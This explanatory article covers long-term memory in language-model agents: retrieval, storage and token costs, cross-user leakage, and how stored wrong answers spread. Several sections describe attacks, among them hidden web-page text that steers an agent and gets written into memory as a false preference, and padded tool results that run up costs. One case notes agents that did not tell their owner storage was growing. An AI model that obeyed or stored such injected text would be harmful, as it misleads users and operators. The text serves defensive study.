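# Unbounded long-term memory in AI agents: storage growth, leakage between users and persistent poisoning

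## How an agent stores and recalls memories, and where limits are missing

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model reads some text, chooses an action such as a web search or a file edit, reads the result and chooses again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so everything it works from must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. Each session of an agent such as Claude Code starts with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. With long-term memory, the agent writes records to a store outside the model and reads some of them back in later sessions. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it has to relearn the directory layout every Monday, and it retries the fix that crashed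 the build on Friday.

### Why a longer context window does not replace a store

*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the obvious alternative, keeping the whole history in the prompt, falls short. Context windows have grown from tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to over a million within two years, but many sessions of dialogue and tool output eventually exceed any fixed window. The computation needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length, and the caches that spare a server from reprocessing old text rarely survive from one session to the next. Models also miss facts in the middle of a long text more often than facts near its ends. Newer models may well get better at finding those facts, but that wouldn't reduce the computation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds that a larger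 window improves recall within a session, but nothing carries its contents into the next one.

Most of the techniques for storing and recalling an agent's memories come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and pastes the best passages into the prompt. People usually assemble that collection beforehand, whereas an agent builds its own from its interactions, adding to it, summarising it and rewriting it as it works. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, but warn that it has become less clear as retrieval systems have become more dynamic.

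Authorship matters for safety because a company can review a staff handbook before anyone searches it, while a collection that grows with every conversation gets no such review unless somebody builds one in. There is also a feedback loop, since the agent's decisions determine what it stores and the stored text shapes its next decisions. As Du notes, one bad write can therefore affect many later steps.

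### One record from conversation to prompt

Suppose a user, Marta, tells a travel assistant in March that she tries to get an aisle seat on long flights because her knee is bad. The system first splits the conversation into units, which may be single turns, fixed-size chunks or whole sessions. A memory writer, often a language model, then decides whether to keep the remark and how to word it. Here it produces "User prefers aisle seats on long flights." Some systems skip this step and index the raw text.

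The stored version leaves out the knee and turns "tries to get" into a preference. Lin and colleagues describe similar shifts in an experiment, where stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Some memory systems also compare the new fact with what the store already holds. Mem0, for instance, decides each time whether to add a record, update an old one or delete one.

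Next, an embedding model turns the sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The store keeps the vector, the text and any labels the developer chose to attach, such as the user's name or the date.

In June Marta asks for a flight to Tokyo in October. The system embeds her request with the same embedding model and compares it with each record, commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}$$

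Here $q$ is the query's vector and $m$ a record's. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products; the denominator multiplies the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Top-k retrieval then picks, from the store $M$, the set of $k$ records with the highest total:

$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq M,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{m\in S}\text{sim}(q,m)$$

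In other words, it sorts the records by score and keeps the first $k$. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the query be $(3,4,0)$, which has length 5, and let the store hold three records with these invented vectors:

| Record | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| User prefers aisle seats on long flights | (4, 3, 0) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
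| User's flight to Rome left three hours late | (0, 5, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| User's passport expires in September | (3, 0, 4) | 9/25 = 0.36 |

With $k=2$, the prompt includes the seat preference and the Rome delay but not the passport record, the one fact that could stop an October trip. Du considers the main difficulty of large stores to be returning the most useful records, not merely the most similar ones. The rule also returns $k$ records even when none of them fits, unless the developer adds a minimum score, and a new record that scores well displaces another.

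The program now pastes the two records into the context window next to Marta's request, and the model offers her an aisle seat. The last stage, which Omri and colleagues call maintenance, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and removes outdated information. If Marta's knee heals, her record should be updated at this stage. The researchers report that in many current systems maintenance is weak or absent and memory accumulates indefinitely.

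### What agents store, and in what form

Marta's seat preference is factual memory, which covers knowledge about the user or the environment. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from experience memory and procedural memory. Experience memory records past actions and their results, such as how the assistant once rebooked a cancelled flight. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up, such as a routine for rebooking any cancelled flight. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its routines as runnable code. Dash and colleagues consider procedural memory the more damaging target for an attacker, because its contents directly govern what the agent does. Hu and colleagues also use three types, but their third is working memory, the notes for the task at hand, instead of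 procedural memory.

Any of these can sit in a vector store of the kind just described, which scales to millions of records. Memory files, by contrast, are read directly, without a similarity score. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that lets the model send requests to view, create, edit or delete text files in a directory, which the developer's application carries out. The programming interface instructs the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own notes into every session on a given code repository, so a false sentence near the top of those notes reaches the model whatever the query.

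Session summaries are a third form. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, a model condenses the older part, and later condenses that summary again. This saves space, but which details are kept depends on the model. Du describes an agent with 50 interactions a day whose first week of 350 turns has been condensed at least three times. A warning from day one never to call the production database directly is the kind of rare detail that tends to be lost. The numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but Du says the failure resembles ones reported in deployed assistants.

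### The four limits a write can lack

Whatever its form, a record enters the store by a write, and a developer can limit that write in four respects.

| Limit | What it restricts | Most direct risk when it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How many records the store holds | Rising cost, and useful records crowded out of the top k |
| Scope | Who may read the record | Cross-user leakage |
| Source | Whose text can cause a write | Memory poisoning |
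| Lifetime | How long the record stays | Outdated, private or false records that remain in use |

Limiting how many records an agent stores is different from limiting how long it keeps them. An agent capped at 1,000 records can still keep a false one for years, and a 30-day expiry does little about an agent that writes 10,000 records in a day. Unrestricted growth takes up disk space, and *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that it also makes agents perform worse, because errors in stored records carry over into later work.

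The similarity formula doesn't account for who owns a record, so the system needs a separate check for that. If the travel company keeps all its customers' records in one store, a colleague of Marta's who asks when passports expire may get Marta's record. To prevent this, the system has to filter records by user before ranking them, which works only if the writer labeled each record with the right user when storing it.

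When stored records have no time limit, any other problem with them lasts longer. Lin and colleagues point out that sensitive content builds up when records never expire and users have no way to delete them. They add that a policy of retaining recently or frequently used records may keep a hostile record, because the agent keeps retrieving it, while legitimate ones expire.

Application developers often have to implement these limits in their own code. Anthropic advises them to cap file sizes and delete memory files that nobody has accessed for a long time, and it gives a per-user directory as one way to arrange storage. An application that does none of this will still run, and will probably look fine in a demonstration with one user and a week of history.

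Source is the hardest of the four to get right, because a write can start in several ways. Dash and colleagues identify four channels:

- Text in the input tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the text specifies.
- A standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's own instructions to the model) asks the agent to save relevant information, and the model judges what qualifies.
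- The context window fills up or the session ends, and a model summarises the history into lasting memory.
- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable skill.

None of these requires the text to come from Marta. Web pages, emails and tool results share the context window with her words, and summarising prompts typically include no instruction to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. In the usual design, nothing inspects a record between the decision to write it and the write itself.

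### Why a model may obey what it retrieves

Developers have largely solved a similar confusion in older software. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and it has no inherent distinction between data and instructions that a developer could enforce.

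The same words can be data in one context and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email, which is plain data when the user has asked for a summary of it. Developers therefore want models to rank their inputs, with the system prompt first, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool results. Retrieved memory has no place in that order, so its rank depends on where the application inserts it. Claude Code used to place user memories in the system prompt, which ranks highest. Anthropic removed them in version 2.1.50 after Cisco researchers reported an attack through that route, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by the software-security organisation OWASP.

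Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem has no complete solution inside the model. Their embeddings are the vectors a model assigns to single tokens, not to whole records. A word such as "write" gets the same vector in a trusted instruction as in a hostile web page, with no tag to mark the difference. Now take any internal representation $Z$ and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, even the best possible guess is wrong with probability

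$$P_e^{\star}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1-\text{TV}(P_{Z\mid\text{trusted}},\,P_{Z\mid\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9 the error is 5 per cent, and it falls to zero only when the distance is 1.

Instructions and data certainly overlap at the level of single tokens, because they share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume that they also overlap in the model's deeper representations, which encode context as well. The theorem is therefore narrower than its title suggests, and it rules out a guarantee but not a low error rate. It also doesn't apply to designs in which a separate program outside the model authorises each memory write. This fits the practical advice in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), which treats delimiters,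 role labels and warnings as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary.

### How memory poisoning differs from prompt injection

Suppose Marta's assistant opens a hotel's web page that contains hidden text meant to steer agents towards a particular booking site. If the assistant immediately recommends that site, this is prompt injection. In an agent without memory, the effect ends with the session, and the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent again to steer it again.

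If the memory writer instead stores "User prefers to book through this site", the agent has a poisoned memory. The record has the same form as the aisle-seat record, and unless the store keeps provenance, nothing shows that one came from Marta and the other from a stranger. The record will still affect bookings even if the hotel takes the page down. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that cross sessions, describes how an agent may keep an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content has gone. Dash and colleagues note that one successful write is enough, whereas ordinary injection needs its text in the context every time.

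For a poisoning attack to work, however, the text must trigger a write, the attacker's meaning must survive the writer's rewording, and a later query must retrieve the record among its top k results. Success therefore depends on the design of the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) runs poisoning tests across different designs and reports that success rates vary substantially.

Defences built for prompt injection are also less effective against poisoned memories. They commonly look for commands hidden in the input, but a poisoned record can start as a false statement, such as a made-up company policy, that contains no command. Weeks may pass between the write and its use, so a detector that examines one turn at a time never examines both together.

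## Storage and cost as one user's history grows in ten memory systems

Size is the easiest of the four limits to study because researchers can feed an agent a longer history and measure what happens. Omri and colleagues did this with ten memory systems, lengthening one user's history from about 64,000 tokens to about 1 million. They tracked disk space, construction time, lookup time and the number of tokens that language models processed. Someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an assistant would reach 1 million in 200 days.

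### What each system does when it writes

The ten systems fall into four groups, which differ mainly in how much work they do before anyone asks a question.

Long-context prompting builds no store in advance and puts the whole history into every prompt, so all the processing happens when a question is asked. With GPT-4.1-mini and histories of about 360,000 tokens, a question took about 38 seconds, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for Mem0 once its store was built.

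The two flat retrieval systems, BM25 and embedRAG, cut the history into chunks and index them without a language model. BM25 records which words occur in which chunk, and embedRAG computes an embedding for each chunk. Both systems only add to the store.

Structure-augmented retrieval systems call a language model at fixed points to organise the text. GraphRAG and HippoRAG v2 extract entities, such as people and places, and the relations between them, then add them to a graph without revising what is already there. Mem0 reduces the conversation to short facts, then checks them against its store. SimpleMem moves a window along the dialogue and condenses each stretch into a few entries.

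In A-Mem, Letta and MIRIX, which are the agentic systems, the model controls when to write and which tool to call. A-Mem links each new note to similar ones and may rewrite those too. Letta gives the model tools for a small core memory and a larger archive. MIRIX sends incoming text to separate extractors for events, facts, procedures and resources.

To measure the resources this work uses, Omri and colleagues gave nine of the systems five histories of about 360,000 tokens each and asked 300 questions in total. They ran Qwen3-32B on one H100 GPU. The totals below cover writing to memory and answering questions, and the call counts include calls to the embedding model.

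| System | Group | Model calls | Time | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embedRAG | Flat | 610 | 14 min | 495 |
| BM25 | Flat | 300 | 16 min | 582 |
| HippoRAG v2 | Structure-augmented | 2,743 | 44 min | 1,339 |
| GraphRAG | Structure-augmented | 3,215 | 1.8 h | 2,082 |
| Mem0 | Structure-augmented | 4,538 | 4.0 h | 4,878 |
| SimpleMem | Structure-augmented | 4,447 | 3.9 h | 5,481 |
| MIRIX | Agentic | 7,655 | 6.0 h | 8,678 |
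| A-Mem | Agentic | 19,230 | 11.8 h | 14,864 |
| Letta | Agentic | 18,394 | 14.4 h | 15,429 |

BM25 made 300 model calls, one for each answer, so it used no model for its writes. Part of Letta's total comes from the researchers feeding it chunks of 512 tokens instead of 4,096, which they did because it kept overflowing its context window.

The hours also overstate the GPU time and energy some systems would need in a busy data centre. Mem0 makes many small calls one after another, and the GPU sits mostly idle between them. When the researchers ran ten Mem0 builds side by side, throughput rose by a factor of 9.6, while the board's power draw rose only from 342 to 431 watts. By those figures, the energy per build falls to about an eighth. HippoRAG v2 already sends its work in large batches, so its throughput rose by a factor of only 1.4. Sharing a GPU doesn't reduce the number of tokens, though,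 and build time is a poor guide to that number. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) reports that A-Mem took 15 hours and 1.49 million tokens to build a store, while another method, LOCOMO, took under an hour and 1.62 million tokens.

More work at write time doesn't reliably improve answers. In the H100 runs, BM25 answered 47.0 per cent of the questions correctly and Letta 27.7 per cent. Omri and colleagues caution that many tasks in their wider benchmark suite favour exact word matching, which is what BM25 does. Still, in *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) found something similar with eleven memory systems and newer models. On the LongMemEval-S benchmark, none of the systems beat two rounds of plain retrieval from the raw history with any of the three models tested. PlugMem and Mem-T did beat it on MINT-Eval, a more demanding benchmark, when they ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

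### Disk space per user

At 1 million tokens, Mem0's store took up about 12 MB and HippoRAG v2's about 62 MB. HippoRAG v2 needs more because it computes separate embeddings for passages, entities and facts. A vector of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each takes 4 KB, far more than the text of a short fact.

Omri and colleagues project these footprints to a service with 100,000 users:

- HippoRAG v2: 62 MB × 100,000 = 6,200,000 MB, or 6.2 TB.
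- Mem0: 12 MB × 100,000 = 1,200,000 MB, or 1.2 TB.
- embedRAG, the smallest: about 0.7 TB, which works out at 7 MB per user.

This assumes that every user has a million tokens of history, and the stores would keep growing after that. By default, none of the systems removes a memory for being old or unused, though Mem0 can delete a fact when a new one replaces it. For most of the systems, disk space grew roughly in proportion to the history.

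Even so, disk space is cheap. At an assumed price of 10 cents per gigabyte per month, the 6.2 TB would cost about $620 a month, or 0.6 cents per user. That is a very small expense for a company that can afford to run a language model for 100,000 people.

### Why the cost of writing can outgrow the store

Token use is harder to dismiss. In Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX it grew faster than the history did, and in Letta the growth accelerated sharply once the history passed 256,000 tokens. Omri and colleagues attribute this to how these systems write records. Before merging or rewriting records, the model searches the existing store and assesses the results, so it has more to assess as the store grows.

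A simple model shows what this does to the total. Suppose each write processes $b$ tokens of new text and also reads every record already in the store, at $s$ tokens per record. The first write finds an empty store, the second finds one record, and write number $i$ finds $i-1$. Over $N$ writes the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(b+s(i-1)\bigr)=bN+s\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The last term grows with the square of $N$, so doubling the number of writes roughly quadruples the cost. If each write instead compares the new record with a fixed number $k$ of its nearest neighbours, the total is at most $(b+ks)N$, and doubling the writes only doubles it. With 1,000 tokens of new text per write, 50 tokens per record and 10 neighbours, the totals come to:

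| Writes | Tokens if each write reads the whole store | Tokens if each write reads 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26 million | 1.5 million |
| 2,000 | 102 million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 2,510 million | 15 million |

At an assumed 10 cents per million tokens, 10,000 writes for a single user cost about $251 in the middle column and $1.50 in the right-hand column. Reading only 1 per cent of the store at each write would divide the quadratic term by 100, but that term would still quadruple each time the number of writes doubled.

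Real systems fall between the two columns. Omri and colleagues report faster-than-linear growth but don't fit a formula to it, and no system can read its whole store at once when the store is larger than the context window. Mem0 stays close to the right-hand column because it looks up similar facts before each decision, and Omri and colleagues don't list it among the systems with faster-than-linear growth. A-Mem's faster-than-linear growth is harder to explain, because it also matches each new note against nearby ones. One possible reason is that rewriting makes those notes longer over time, so the same number of neighbours contains more text.

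Capping the number of records removes the quadratic term. With at most 500 records, no write in this example reads more than 26,000 tokens, and 10,000 writes read at most 260 million tokens in total. Omri and colleagues recommend pruning or compaction for this reason, though they measured the systems only in their default configurations.

Retrieval latency stayed nearly flat as the history grew from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, because an index lets the search skip most of the records. A developer who watches only response times will therefore not notice the rising cost of writing to memory. Response times also don't show whether the search still finds the right record.

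### When writing falls behind

Slow writes cause a different problem when a session starts before the previous one is in the store. The operator can make the new session wait, which the user notices, or let it start immediately, in which case the agent reads stale memory. Omri and colleagues measure staleness as the number of earlier sessions not yet in the store when a query arrives.

They tested this on 20 physics tasks from the MemoryArena benchmark, in which later sessions depend on results from earlier ones. They recorded how long each system took to write each session to memory. BM25 needed about a thousandth of a second, and Mem0 and MIRIX about ten seconds, with some writes taking more than 100 seconds when new text set off several rounds of consolidation. Then they replayed the sessions with a new one arriving every five seconds. When sessions did not wait for earlier writes to finish,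 SimpleMem, MIRIX, Letta, Mem0 and A-Mem fell at least one session behind, while BM25 and embedRAG kept up.

If a write takes ten seconds and a new session arrives every five, the system completes one write for every two arrivals, and the backlog grows for as long as sessions arrive at that rate. When the 21st session begins, after 100 seconds, ten of the previous 20 sessions are not yet in the store. By the 41st session, 20 are missing.

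Five seconds is an unusually short interval for a personal assistant. Someone who opens a travel app twice a month leaves any of these systems plenty of time to process new memories, so the result matters more for automated agents that hand work to one another all day. The delay can still affect a single user after a correction. If Marta tells the assistant that she has renewed her passport and asks for a flight a minute later, it may still read the old expiry date. Amazon's AgentCore service stores the raw conversation in short-term memory first, and a separate background process then extracts the long-term records. An application could get the latest information during this delay by also reading the raw conversation.

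A backlog may also appear only after months of use. In systems where each write processes more tokens as the store grows, writes probably take longer too, so a system that keeps up in its first month may fall behind by its twelfth. For systems that merge or rewrite records, Omri and colleagues advise operators to monitor the cost of each additional chunk and compact the store when it rises.

### Size and expiry settings in current products

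Products offer limits on size and lifetime, but few apply unless a developer turns them on. Mem0, one of the ten systems, is also a commercial product. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, memories never expire unless they are given an expiry date. Once that date passes, searches exclude the record, so it no longer takes up a place in the top k results. The record stays in storage, however, and a program can still retrieve it by its identifier. Mem0's hosted platform also has an optional decay setting, which ranks long-unused memories lower but deletes nothing. To free the space or honour a user's request for erasure, the developer has to call the delete function.

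OpenSearch, an open-source search engine with a memory feature for agents, can limit records by age, number or both, and a background job deletes records that exceed the limits. These limits are also off by default.

The preview version of Microsoft's Foundry memory service limits each scope, typically one user, to 10,000 memories and each store to 100 scopes. With one scope per user, an application with 100,000 users would need 1,000 stores. The service accepts 1,000 update requests a minute, so a runaway agent that added one record per request could fill a scope in ten minutes. Developers can also set a default lifetime for all new records in a store.

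Amazon's AgentCore requires an expiry setting of between 1 and 365 days, according to AWS's reference page *Memory*. The setting applies only to raw events in short-term memory, as AWS's *Create an AgentCore Memory* explains. The long-term records extracted from those events have no built-in automatic deletion, according to HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a repost of an AWS article. The conversation in which Marta mentioned her knee would therefore expire within a year, but the seat preference extracted from it would stay until somebody deleted it.

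The AWS article describes agents that ran in production without such deletion. After some months, a customer support agent treated a billing dispute as open four months after the company had resolved it. Another agent repeated deployment advice from a runbook that its owners had since replaced. The article's remedy is a nightly program that deletes records older than 90 days, scores the rest by age and use, and has a language model merge the low-scoring ones in batches of ten. For 1,000 memories, of which a fifth score low, this takes about 20 model calls and costs one or two cents a night. For 100,000 memories, the cost could reach an estimated $50 to $100 a month.

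Such an expiry rule limits the size of the store. An agent that writes 20 records a day and deletes each after 90 days levels off at 1,800 records. But the rule also deletes records that are still true. The AWS article recommends keeping facts and preferences for 6 to 12 months, but the program it supplies applies one expiry setting to all records. With the 90-day default, a seat preference from early March would be gone by mid-June.

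### Attacks that run up the cost

If every stored record makes later work more expensive, an attacker could try to raise an agent's costs by filling its long-term memory. No published study appears to have measured how large that increase could be. The closest measurements are of the history an agent keeps within one session.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, studied agents that call a remote tool under an attacker's control. The tool returns a plausible but padded result and encourages another call. The agent's software keeps each result in the conversation, and the model provider charges for the whole conversation again at every step. With a starting prompt of $P$ tokens and $T$ tokens added at each step, $N$ calls process

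$$N P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

tokens, which has the same form as the sum for a memory writer that reads its whole store.

In 243 runs across six model families, the largest total was 14,293 times the size of the session's first input. This ratio depends heavily on the length of that input. For example, a session of 20 calls that each add 2,000 tokens processes 400 times its first prompt if that prompt has 1,000 tokens and 3,820 times if it has 100, although the bill is almost the same. Dollar amounts are easier to interpret. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and the most expensive harmless one cost 2.5 cents.

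Zhang and colleagues also tested software that stops carrying the full history forward. Across two providers, keeping the raw history raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36 per cent, after allowing for the lower price of cached text. Deleting old results saved money, but agents then completed only 2 of 12 tasks that needed earlier results. When the software compressed the results instead, they completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. Only 13 of 24 legitimate workflows succeeded under a fixed spending limit of 10 cents, compared with 22 when the software allowed more spending as the task made progress.

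In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher who did not own the agents asked two of them to remember all their conversations with her. Each kept a file on her, and the owner confirmed that the files grew with every exchange, but the study does not report their sizes. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and after ten of them the owner's email server stopped working. The attachments, roughly 100 MB in total, caused that failure, and the text files probably contributed very little. The agents did not tell the owner that storage use was growing.

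## Agents that store every task they complete

A growing store costs more to run and can also make the agent perform worse. Many agents save each finished task with their solution, then retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples for the next task. An agent that saves everything will also use its own mistakes as examples. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this effect in three agents, running mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

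### Four rules for what to store

EHRAgent writes code that answers clinicians' questions about hospital records. It worked through 2,392 questions, retrieving four earlier solutions for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It handled 2,000 recorded traffic situations, using one earlier case as an example for each. CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the most likely type of attack from a list. It classified 1,200 cases, using three examples for each.

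The driving agent started with 180 records and the other two with 100. Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for adding to them:

- Fixed memory adds nothing, so the agent keeps using its starting examples, most of which came with correct solutions.
- Storing everything adds each task and the agent's solution, right or wrong.
- Selection by a model adds a solution only if a language model approves it.
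- Selection by ground truth adds a solution only if it agrees with the answer in the dataset. A driving path passes if its average distance from the recorded path is below 2.5.

The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Rule | Medical | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
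| Storing everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Selection by a model | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Selection by ground truth | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

The medical and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. The intrusion agent barely changed, with scores of 60.25 and 60.00 per cent, a difference of three cases out of 1,200. This may be because about 60 per cent of its new records were right, compared with 13 per cent of the medical agent's, so its examples misled it less often.

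Selection by ground truth worked best for all three agents. Selection by a model nearly doubled the medical agent's score, but the driving agent did worse with it than with fixed memory.

The record counts show that the models were lenient judges. The intrusion agent's store grew by 983 records although the agent got only 728 cases right, so its judge accepted at least 255 wrong answers. More than half of the medical agent's final store must have been wrong, yet its accuracy was still 31 per cent. The medical agent's only judge was its own signal that it had finished the task. That signal at least keeps out runs that the agent never completed, which may be the worst examples to copy.

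### Why agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. For the medical agent, they measured the similarity of questions with embeddings and the similarity of programs with a code plagiarism detector. Both rose together as the store grew. The driving agent showed the same pattern on two larger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

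This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers plotted running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, and two averages that both rise as a store fills will correlate even if neither affects the other. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stored runs more directly by altering the records that agents retrieved. When they emptied a stored run or replaced it with one from an unrelated task, success rates fell substantially on most tasks. Tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave similar results, so newer models also depend on their stored runs.

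The same agents often ignored condensed lessons. When Zhao and colleagues garbled a lesson or filled it with meaningless symbols, performance changed little. Full runs also mattered less for some knowledge questions, which the models could often answer from their training. Experience-following is therefore strongest when an agent retrieves all the steps of an earlier task, as all three agents in the 2025 study do.

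### How one wrong solution spreads

Copying is useful when the stored solution is right. When it is wrong, the error can pass from record to record, which Xiong and colleagues call error propagation. An invented example with the medical agent shows the steps:

1. A clinician asks how many patients the hospital admitted with pneumonia in March. The agent's code counts admissions, so a patient who came in twice counts twice. The agent stores the question and the code.
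2. Another clinician asks how many patients the hospital admitted with sepsis in April. The pneumonia record ranks first because the questions are nearly identical. The agent reuses the code with a new diagnosis and month, and stores the result.
3. A question about asthma in May now retrieves both records. The model has two examples that agree with each other, and both count admissions.

Deleting the pneumonia record at this point would leave the same error in the sepsis record. Nobody in this chain intends harm, but an attacker could start such a chain by deliberately planting a wrong solution.

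A short calculation gives an idea of how far accuracy can fall. Let $a$ be the chance of a right answer when the retrieved example is right, and $b$ the chance when it is wrong. Suppose each batch of tasks draws its examples from the previous batch, in which a share $x_n$ of the answers was right. Then

$$x_{n+1}=a\,x_n+b\,(1-x_n)$$

With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.1$, again invented, an agent that starts with only correct examples gets 60 per cent of the first batch right. Accuracy falls to 40, 30 and 25 per cent over the next three batches and approaches $b/(1-a+b)$, or 20 per cent. An agent that stores only its right answers stays at 60 per cent. A real store mixes old and new records, which would slow the decline. The formula also leaves out the benefit of a larger store, which is more likely to contain a close match for the next task. This probably explains why selection by ground truth beat fixed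 memory.

Storing every task makes the memory both larger and less accurate, so Xiong and colleagues ran a control to separate the two effects. The driving agent retrieved the same examples, but the researchers replaced its own path in each one with the recorded correct path. The agent immediately did better with the corrected examples under every storage rule. Its lead then widened when the agent stored everything and when a model selected what to store. When tasks were selected using ground truth, the agent using its own paths gradually caught up and moved ahead after roughly 2,000 tasks.

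With corrected examples, storing everything also performed about as well as storing only what a model selected, even though it produced a store nearly twice as large. This control suggests that stored wrong answers caused most of the harm from unrestricted growth, and that about a thousand extra records did little damage as long as they were correct. The control covers only the driving agent.

### When a correct record is a bad example

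A record can contain the right answer and still be a poor guide to a similar task. Suppose the medical agent has stored a correct program that counts the patients who received a certain drug during their stay. A clinician then asks how many received it within a day of admission. The questions look alike, but the new one requires comparing two times, which the stored program doesn't do. The agent may copy the program anyway. Even if it works out its own solution, the record has taken one of the four places for examples.

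Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. They identify such records by high similarity between the questions and low similarity between the outputs. In the medical agent, records that a usefulness test later deleted had much lower output similarity than those it kept, although question similarity was about the same. The researchers offer this as an explanation for why deletion helped, but the evidence is correlational.

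### Deleting by frequency and by usefulness

They tested two deletion rules and a combination of them. The first removes records that the agent rarely retrieves. Let $f_t(i)$ be the number of times the agent has retrieved record $i$ by task $t$. Every $T$ tasks, the system deletes the record if

$$f_t(i)-f_{t-T}(i)\le\alpha$$

The medical agent used $T=200$ and $\alpha=0$, so it deleted any record it had not retrieved in the last 200 tasks. The other two agents used $T=300$ and $\alpha=1$.

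The second rule looks at what happened when the agent used a record as an example. Let $u_{i,m}$ be the evaluator's score for the $m$-th task that retrieved record $i$. Once the agent has retrieved the record more than $n$ times, the system deletes it if its average score is too low:

$$\frac{1}{f_t(i)}\sum_{m=1}^{f_t(i)}u_{i,m}\le\beta$$

A record can be deleted only after a minimum number of retrievals, set at about five, so one or two unlucky tasks are not enough to remove it. When ground truth was available, the medical agent used $\beta=0.7$, meaning a record had to contribute to a right answer more than 70 per cent of the time. The driving agent used an equivalent rule based on its average distance from the correct path.

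In the next table, the evaluator both selects new records and scores old ones.

| Evaluator | Deletion rule | Medical | Driving | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | None | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Ground truth | Frequency | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Ground truth | Usefulness | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Ground truth | Combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |
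| Model | None | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Model | Frequency | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Model | Usefulness | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Model | Combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |

Deleting records by frequency removed between 60 and 85 per cent of them and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. It reduces storage costs but does little to improve accuracy.

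With ground truth, deleting by usefulness raised the scores of all three agents. The medical agent gained almost four points. Every solution it added had already passed the check, so the gain is very unlikely to come from removing wrong answers, but it is consistent with the idea that some correct records are bad examples. The combined rule kept 248 records, about a tenth as many as storing everything, and reached 42.88 per cent accuracy, more than three times as high.

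Xiong and colleagues also limited the medical agent's store to 100 records, deleting the record with the lowest average score whenever the store exceeded the limit. The agent still did better than with the 100 fixed records it had started from. In another test, they sorted the tasks into three groups by similarity and presented one group after another, so that earlier records became less relevant. Accuracy under the combined rule generally stayed close to its level on the unsorted tasks.

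### Two formulas that do not fit the results

According to the paper, deletion by frequency keeps the number of records $M$ below $\alpha TK$, where $K$ is the number of records the agent retrieves per task. For the medical agent, $\alpha$ is zero, so the limit would be zero, but the table shows 302 and 379 records.

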